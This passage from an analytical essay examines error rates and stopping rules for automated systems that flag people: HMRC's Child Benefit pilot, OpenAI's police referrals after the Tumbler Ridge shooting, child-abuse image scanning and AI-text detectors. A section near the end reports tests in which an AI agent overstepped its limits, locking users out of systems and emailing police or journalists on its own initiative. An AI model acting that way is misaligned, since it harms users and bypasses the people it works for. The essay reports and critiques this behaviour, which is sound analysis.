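The National Audit Office still supports using travel data. It concluded that HMRC must keep trying new ways to tackle fraud and "should not be deterred by this experience". Dunton (2026), in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, reports that the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also praised the pilot while criticising how HMRC managed the rollout. This seems fair, since HMRC found about 9,300 people it judged ineligible, and its older methods were poor at finding claimants who had left the country without telling it.

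HMRC started again in March 2026 with a different process. Claimants now get at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and another month before it makes a final decision. Staff do the payroll check first, and the travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC excludes Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland, and it asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four.

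At first HMRC opened only 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled each one. It moved to 100 a week in the second half of April. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 cases, more than twice as many as 100 a week would have produced. About 650 had closed, and almost half of the claimants in those cases were ineligible.

The flags are still wrong about half the time, only slightly less often than in the first rollout. The main improvement is that eligible parents who answer the letter now keep their payments. Marks does not give the number of eligible people whose payments HMRC has suspended under the new process, which would be the best measure of whether it is working.

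### Retesting after a change

Before expanding a pilot, an agency should write down everything the pilot's result depended on: the data sources and the period they cover, the order of the checks, who carries them out, the letters, and what happens to people who don't reply. If any of these changes, the agency should test again before acting against anyone. It can run a few hundred new cases through both the old and new processes while payments continue, then investigate those where the results differ.

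A small edit to a letter may need only a quick test with claimants rather than a new pilot, but someone outside the team making the edit should decide whether it is small. The staff at HMRC's workshop were solving a real staffing problem and were badly placed to see how their solution would harm claimants.

HMRC may soon need such a test. It expects to save less than it forecast, and Marks says it is considering a longer search period to make up some of the difference. It plans to exclude absences that ended before the benefit award and to avoid investigating people twice for the same absence. These safeguards are sensible, but the length of the search period also changed in 2025 without anyone noticing, so HMRC should measure the error rate for the older absences separately.

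### Limiting the early volume

An agency learns about its mistakes only after a delay, and it can harm many people in the meantime. The number of wrongful suspensions before the first results arrive is roughly

weekly suspensions × weeks until results × share that are wrong.

If results take eight weeks and half the suspensions are wrong, an agency that suspends 50 people a week will wrongly suspend 200 before the first ones arrive, and one that suspends 5,000 a week will wrongly suspend 20,000. The agency should decide how many wrongful suspensions it could accept if the pilot's results proved misleading, and use that number to set a weekly cap.

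HMRC started its first rollout slowly but expanded it without waiting for results. Judging by its weekly counts, only about 240 of the first 2,000 enquiries had closed when the expansion began in mid-September. HMRC opened more than 90% of the cases after that.

### A stopping rule

The agency should also decide in advance what result would make it stop. Suppose it will tolerate wrong suspensions in up to 20% of cases. If the true share is 20%, it should expect 20 wrong suspensions in the first 100 closed cases, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 4. The agency should stop if it finds more than 28, because a result more than two standard deviations above the limit would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

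With more cases, the agency can detect smaller breaches of the limit.

| Closed cases | Wrong suspensions expected at 20% | Stop if more than | Chance of stopping if the true share is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 28 | about 21% |
| 400 | 80 | 96 | about 66% |
| 1,600 | 320 | 352 | over 99% |

At 100 cases, the agency would almost certainly detect a system that was wrong 40% of the time but would usually miss one that was wrong 25% of the time, so a count of 28 or fewer errors does not justify expanding. The agency could require 12 or fewer, which is two standard deviations below the limit, and keep the cap in place if there are 13 to 28. It should decide in advance when to count errors, because a system that meets the limit is more likely to fail by chance if staff test it every day. It should still stop at once if someone finds an obvious fault, such as missing return journeys.

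HMRC's pilot would have failed this test because about 39 of every 100 suspensions were wrong. Under a 20% limit, HMRC would have had to ask for evidence before suspending payments. It could instead have chosen a 40% limit, but a named official would then have had to defend that figure.

### Cases that close early

The first cases to close may not be typical. At the end of November 2025, only 8% of the closed cases in HMRC's rollout were ineligible. The share was 41% by the end of February and 39% by July. HMRC could restore a payment as soon as payroll records or a phone call confirmed that someone was eligible, but confirming that someone was ineligible usually took longer.

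Early results can also make a system look better than it is. HMRC first said that nearly three quarters of the pilot's enquiries had found ineligible claims, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025), but the final figure was 61%. Successful appeals probably explain the drop, since The Detail reports that about 14% of the pilot's ineligibility findings were later overturned.

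Following the first 100 people suspended is safer than following the first 100 whose cases close. Once 29 of the 100 people suspended prove eligible, the agency can stop without waiting for the rest, because later results cannot lower that number. Before expanding, it should wait until nearly all 100 cases have closed and any appeals have finished, or count every unresolved case as an error. In HMRC's rollout, 45% of everyone suspended had proved eligible by the end of November, so a 20% limit was already exceeded, however the 12,000 open cases turned out.

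### What to do after stopping

When HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025, about 20,800 were still open, and many of those families were presumably still without payments. A stopping rule should therefore cover people the agency has already flagged. The simplest approach is to restart their payments while staff check the cases again. For a family with two children, four weeks of Child Benefit costs about £180, which HMRC can try to recover if the family turns out to be ineligible.

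Stopping a system that was within its limit also costs money. HMRC originally estimated that it lost £10 million to £30 million a year to claimants who had left the UK, so a one-month pause might cost £1 million to £2.5 million. HMRC called its annual estimate conservative, but even a pause costing several times as much would be a modest price for avoiding thousands of wrongful suspensions. The official who decides when to restart should not be responsible for meeting the savings target.

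## AI systems that ban, report or accuse people

Some AI companies screen as many people as governments do. OpenAI checks the conversations of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users for signs that someone is planning violence, and it reports some of the people it flags to the police. The steps that apply to a benefit agency also apply here, but OpenAI has published few of the numbers needed to carry them out.

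### How OpenAI decides whom to report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes roughly this process:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, scan what users write and how they behave.
2. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on for closer review.
3. If they ban someone, the company closes the account and tries to stop the person opening another. The user can appeal.
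4. A small share of cases gets a deeper investigation using structured criteria. If the investigators find an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

A threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and seems able to carry it out, and imminent if the violence seems close. OpenAI attaches no probability to either word, so its reviewers set the threshold by their own judgement.

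### The account banned in June 2025

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims were at the local secondary school, and five of those six were children.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that staff had considered both banning it and referring it to the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", so they only banned it. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account.

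Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* says that about a dozen OpenAI staff reviewed the posts. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they debated whether to contact Canadian police. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that OpenAI's investigations team recommended a referral and was turned down twice, partly because of worries about the company's reputation and valuation. OpenAI denies that such worries played any part, and no court has tested the claim.

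The reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June 2025, since the attack came eight months later, but that makes the imminence standard look worse. Although imminence is a sensible test for whether officers should go to someone's house immediately, it is a poor test for whether anyone should look into a person who may become dangerous over several months, when there is still time to find out more.

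The police also had information that OpenAI lacked. TechCrunch reports that officers had been to the family's home after Van Rootselaar started a fire there. She had also apparently made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting in a mall. A referral could have brought some of this evidence together, but nobody can know whether the police would have acted on it.

### Looser criteria and 200 referrals

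OpenAI now accepts that there may be an imminent risk even if a user never mentions a target, a weapon or a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria.

She wrote in her letter that OpenAI began changing the criteria "several months" before late February 2026, apparently before the shooting. If so, OpenAI had a record of the account and a rule that would have caught it, but either did not recheck its old bans or did not recognise the case when it did. An operator that loosens a threshold because the old one missed dangerous people should also apply the new one to cases it recently rejected.

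OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag, and his lawyer says he is innocent.

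A case in Florida gives stronger evidence that referrals can work. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), drawing on USA Today, reports that a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. Police visited her and learned that he had been harassing her for weeks. He pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and two other felonies, and received eight years' probation. Her screenshots were independent evidence, so the case did not depend on what he had typed into a chatbot, some of which may have been untrue. He claimed to have bought several guns, but 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, reports that his lawyer later said he owned none.

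In both cases the investigators apparently received only the user's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. This is a bad way to report a flagged conversation, because the replies can change how the messages should be interpreted. A description of a murder may look like a plan on its own but like part of a novel when read with the replies. The replies could equally show that the user had rejected every attempt to treat it as fiction.

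### A calculation for 500 million users

These figures are invented, because OpenAI has not published the real ones. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence. Over a year, its classifier flags 90% of the planners (900 people) and 0.01% of everyone else (about 50,000 innocent people), so its precision is 1.8%.

This classifier has a likelihood ratio of 9,000, higher than SKYNET's, but it still produces 56 wrong flags for every right one, because only one user in 500,000 is a planner. Nobody knows the true number of planners, and the results depend on it as follows:

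| Planners among 500 million users | Planners flagged | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 50,000 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 50,000 | 15% |

If 0.01% were the weekly rate instead of the yearly one, the classifier could flag up to 2.6 million innocent users in a year.

Human reviewers therefore have to filter out most of the false positives. Suppose they confirm 90% of the 900 planners, or 810 people. If they also confirm 5% of the 50,000 innocent users, the company will report 2,500 innocent people, and 24% of its reports will be right. If they confirm 1%, it will report 500, and 62% will be right. For nine reports in ten to be right, the reviewers could confirm only about 90 innocent users, or one in 550. That standard is demanding because reviewers are reading fiction, jokes and angry rants, and usually can't call the user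 to ask what they meant.

At the third-quarter pace, OpenAI makes about 800 referrals a year. Even if every one were wrong, an innocent user in a population of 500 million would face a risk of only about 1 in 600,000 a year. But the share of referrals that are wrong could still be 5% or 80%, and that difference matters a great deal to the police officer who receives one.

### The case for reporting more

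Van Dort argues that US law should require companies to report serious threats. The Stored Communications Act allows them to disclose messages in an emergency but does not require it, and Canadian law is similar. This leaves the choice to private companies, which have no clear guidelines. Van Dort notes that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to tell the authorities about suspected threats to life or safety.

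The cost rule supports the case for more reporting more strongly than the low precision suggests. If a wrongful police visit is a thousandth as bad as a mass shooting, and a visit would prevent one shooting in ten, then a visit is justified when the probability of an attack is at least about 1%. The average flag in the example, at 1.8%, is above that threshold even before anyone reviews it. So people can favor more reporting without believing that most reports would be right.

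### The case for reporting less

The same rule would send the police to 50,000 innocent people a year. Some of those visits would do much more harm than the calculation assumes, because a frightened person may react badly to officers at the door. Van Dort says OpenAI itself raised this risk. The company that makes the referral also cannot control what the police do with it, and they may do much more than visit. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody.

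In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist, who writes on Canadian internet law, objects to requiring companies to report suspicious conversations with a chatbot. Technology companies handle nearly everything people write, so the duty would presumably extend to emails, texts and documents stored online. Geist thinks that would encourage companies to watch their users more closely.

People might also stop confiding in chatbots. A user with violent thoughts who fears the police may say nothing, and then nobody can flag the conversation or steer the user towards help. I know of no good estimate of how many people this would affect, but it could mean that more reporting prevents less violence.

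Hindsight distorts this argument because the only banned account most people have heard of is the one whose owner went on to kill. If OpenAI bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content (another invented number) and one of the owners carries out an attack, reporting every ban would produce 9,999 false alarms. OpenAI could improve on this guess by asking police forces to check, under strict privacy rules, how many owners in a sample of previously banned accounts were later charged with violence.

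OpenAI was probably right to stop requiring a target and a date, and it should further relax its requirement that a threat be imminent, as long as non-urgent cases go somewhere other than an emergency police line. Van Dort proposes a tip line where experts decide which reports the police should see. This would help with borderline cases, but Van Dort would have companies send the tip line everything their algorithms flag as a serious threat. In the example, that is 50,900 people a year, most of whom a company's own reviewers could have cleared.

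Penalties could lead companies to send even more mistaken reports. The American law on child abuse images, which Van Dort takes as a model, fines large providers up to $850,000 for failing to report. If a similar law on threats fined companies for missed reports but not for careless ones, companies would lower their reporting thresholds to protect themselves.

### Lawsuits and a Canadian bill

The courts may settle whether OpenAI had any duty. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims, and Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province has sued too. OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), it argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient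 threatens an identifiable person. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI made a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The hearing on the Tumbler Ridge motion is due on 11 February 2027.

OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. This is a reasonable defence of how the chatbot answered but a much weaker defence of the monitoring, because a user whose prompts were refused that often ought to be easy to find.

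The judge has ordered the release of most of the conversations, with some details about weapons and explosives removed. Outsiders will then be able to assess whether the June 2025 messages met the standard, which is rarely possible with systems of this kind.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026, and a parliamentary committee was still examining it in early December. The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act "responsibly" and require crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence (paNOW, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (Winnipeg Free Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Geist, in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), objects that it leaves dozens of key issues to later regulations.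 If one of those issues is when a company must call the police, officials will set the most important threshold after Parliament has finished debating.

### Scanning for images of child abuse

OpenAI reports far more people over child abuse than over violence. It sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house, in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. This figure counts reports rather than people, and OpenAI may send several reports about one user or image. US law requires companies to report child abuse material once they know about it, but not to search for it.

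Companies search for abuse images in two ways, with very different error rates. One is hash matching, in which software reduces each image to a short code and compares it with the codes of images that investigators have already confirmed as abuse. Hany Farid, who helped develop the widely used PhotoDNA system, has put its rate of false matches at about one in 50 billion. At that rate, a service that checked 5 billion images a day would get about one false match every ten days. The larger risk is that somebody has put a harmless picture in the database by mistake.

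Hash matching cannot find new images, so some companies also use classifiers that judge what a picture shows. The European Commission's 2022 impact assessment for its proposed law on child abuse material cites a classifier made by the charity Thorn that can reach 99.9% precision while finding 80% of the abuse images in a dataset. That precision applies only to the dataset. If half of the test images showed abuse, the figures imply a false positive rate of 0.08%. Among ordinary photographs, where perhaps one in a million shows abuse, about one in a thousand of the classifier's flags would be correct.

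Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged 99,375 of them (48%) irrelevant under German criminal law. That share is not a classifier's error rate, because an image can be illegal in the United States but legal in Germany, and a scanner can correctly recognise a picture that turns out not to be criminal. Irish police told the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that of 4,192 reports in 2020, 852 were confirmed abuse material and 471 were false positives.

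A wrong report can seriously harm an innocent person. In 2022 The New York Times reported on Mark, a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google, whose software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found he had committed no crime, but Google would not restore the account, even when he sent it the police report. He lost his email, years of photographs and his phone number, so the detective could not reach him by phone or email.

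Human reviewers at Google also checked the pictures, and Google told the newspaper that they had seen no rash. The reviewers had the same pictures as the software, without the doctor's messages. As with Michigan's investigators, a second check that uses the same evidence tends to repeat the same mistake.

EU law on this scanning has been provisional for years. The EU's privacy rules would normally stop email and messaging services from scanning private messages, so a 2021 regulation temporarily exempted services looking for child abuse. Lawmakers extended the exemption to 3 April 2026, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed a further extension. In 2022 the Commission had proposed a permanent law that would have let authorities order companies to scan. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a version that kept scanning voluntary, but they still had to negotiate it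 with the European Parliament.

The 2021 regulation went further than most laws on classifiers by requiring companies to publish their error rates and to correct the consequences of mistakes without delay. It also required them to keep errors as low as possible, but it set no maximum.

### Software that accuses students

Universities use AI-text detectors to look for essays that students did not write themselves. Turnitin, the best-known supplier, has said that its detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human-written documents, and that it accepts missing about 15% of AI-written text to keep false flags that low.

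Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the previous year, and a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. If AI had written 10% of the papers, the detector would have correctly flagged about 6,400 and wrongly flagged 675, a precision of about 90%. Precision would be much lower in a search for terrorists, because they are far rarer than AI-written essays.

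A 1% false positive rate may still be too high for a misconduct finding. If errors are independent, a student who writes 40 essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one wrong flag. In practice, a detector that wrongly flags an essay because of the student's style will tend to flag that student's other essays too, so a few students may face several accusations, each of which seems to confirm the last.

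Independent tests give very mixed results. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays. They made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The seven did not include Turnitin's detector, and they are now old. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that a newer detector, Pangram, made almost no errors of either kind. They also suggest that institutions first set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate they will tolerate, and then see which detectors meet it. This is the right order, but few buyers of classifiers seem to follow it.

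A low error rate does not help much if a university cannot check whether a flag is correct. In October 2025 Australia's ABC News reported that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. It also reported that the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating. The university said the totals were overstated. One nursing student waited six months to be cleared, and her results were withheld while she was applying for jobs. The university stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025.

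Nobody can prove who wrote an essay by inspecting it, so universities have often asked students to produce drafts and browsing histories. This is a milder form of Robodebt's mistake, which was to make people disprove an automated accusation. A short conversation about the essay is a fairer second check. A student's failure to explain the argument is better evidence than a classifier's score, although being able to explain it doesn't prove authorship.

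### Agents that contact the authorities

AI agents, which can send emails and use other software by themselves, could report people without human review. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described tests in which the model had access to tools, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user, and instructions to take initiative or act boldly. It sometimes locked users out of computer systems, or emailed journalists and the police. In one example, it wrote to the US drug regulator about falsified clinical trial data. The tests were artificial, and the instructions were unusual.

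Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Why do language model agents whistleblow?*, tested models from several developers and found that reporting rates varied widely. Agents reported much more often when told to act morally, and less often when given a more complicated task or a detailed workflow to follow. So a business could edit a few lines of its agent's instructions without realising that it had changed the threshold for reporting people.

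Tests like Anthropic's roughly measure sensitivity, because they show how often an agent reports wrongdoing planted by the testers. Setting a tolerance requires the false positive rate, which has to be measured on many realistic cases where the files suggest wrongdoing by people who are innocent, such as an audit exercise, a draft with placeholder data or an email forged by a rival. If agents carried out 100 million office tasks a year and made a mistaken report in one of every 100,000, they would make 1,000 false accusations a year.

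No developer appears to have published a maximum rate for such mistakes. Anthropic has come closest by trying to rule out the behaviour. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 says that reporting severe misconduct could be right in principle, but that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and mistakes could do great harm. That seems the right policy for now, since an agent usually sees only a small part of an organisation's records and cannot interview anyone. The drawback is that an agent that finds a real fraud will not report it to outsiders without permission.

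Anthropic's staff can still report users. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) describes two police referrals within six weeks and notes that the company has published no threshold for either.

### What changes when a company runs the classifier

A chatbot company will probably never know what fraction of its users are planning murder (the base rate) or what fraction of those users its classifier flags (the sensitivity). Unlike a benefit agency, it has no power to investigate a random sample of its users, and people planning murder are too rare to show up in one.

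Its software also changes much faster. The Florida man's messages began in March and his case ended in August. A company that replaces its detection model every few months may not learn how reliable a model's flags were until it has stopped using that model. It should keep a fixed set of old conversations with known outcomes and run every new detection model on them before release. It should also test the detection model when it releases a new version of the chatbot, since that may change what users write.

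The same referral to the police can have very different results depending on the country. A Florida court gave one man probation, while Brazilian police held another for weeks. A report about an angry message could be far more dangerous in a country that jails its critics. A company that operates in many countries needs a higher threshold for referrals where it cannot trust what the police will do, or should make none there.

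Users have weaker rights than the claimants and travellers in the government cases. OpenAI lets people appeal against a ban, but its description of the process includes no way to contest a referral to the police, and someone the police quietly investigate and rule out may never find out. Mark's experience shows that a company doesn't have to accept even a police finding of innocence.

The arithmetic and the order of the decisions carry over unchanged. Applied to OpenAI's reporting of violence, they leave these gaps:

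| Decision | What OpenAI has said | What an outsider would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting false flags | It has hundreds of millions of users | The number flagged each year |
| Measuring errors | It made over 200 referrals in one quarter | How many proved wrong, and how many are unresolved |
| Setting the threshold | The risk must be imminent and credible | How likely violence has to be |
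| Comparing groups | It will take account of the Canadian context | Error rates by language and country |
| Authority | Outside experts help with the criteria | Who approves a change, and who can refuse it |
| Acting on a flag | Staff review flagged cases | How often reviewers confirm known false flags |
| Correcting mistakes | Users can appeal against bans | A way to withdraw a mistaken referral |
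| Stopping | It will reassess its automated thresholds periodically | The level of error that would make it stop |

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing bans or referrals by country, and that it will decide for itself which findings are meaningful. Most of the right-hand column would fit on one page and would not help anyone evade detection. The share of referrals that proved wrong would be the hardest entry to fill in, because police forces would have to tell the company what they found.
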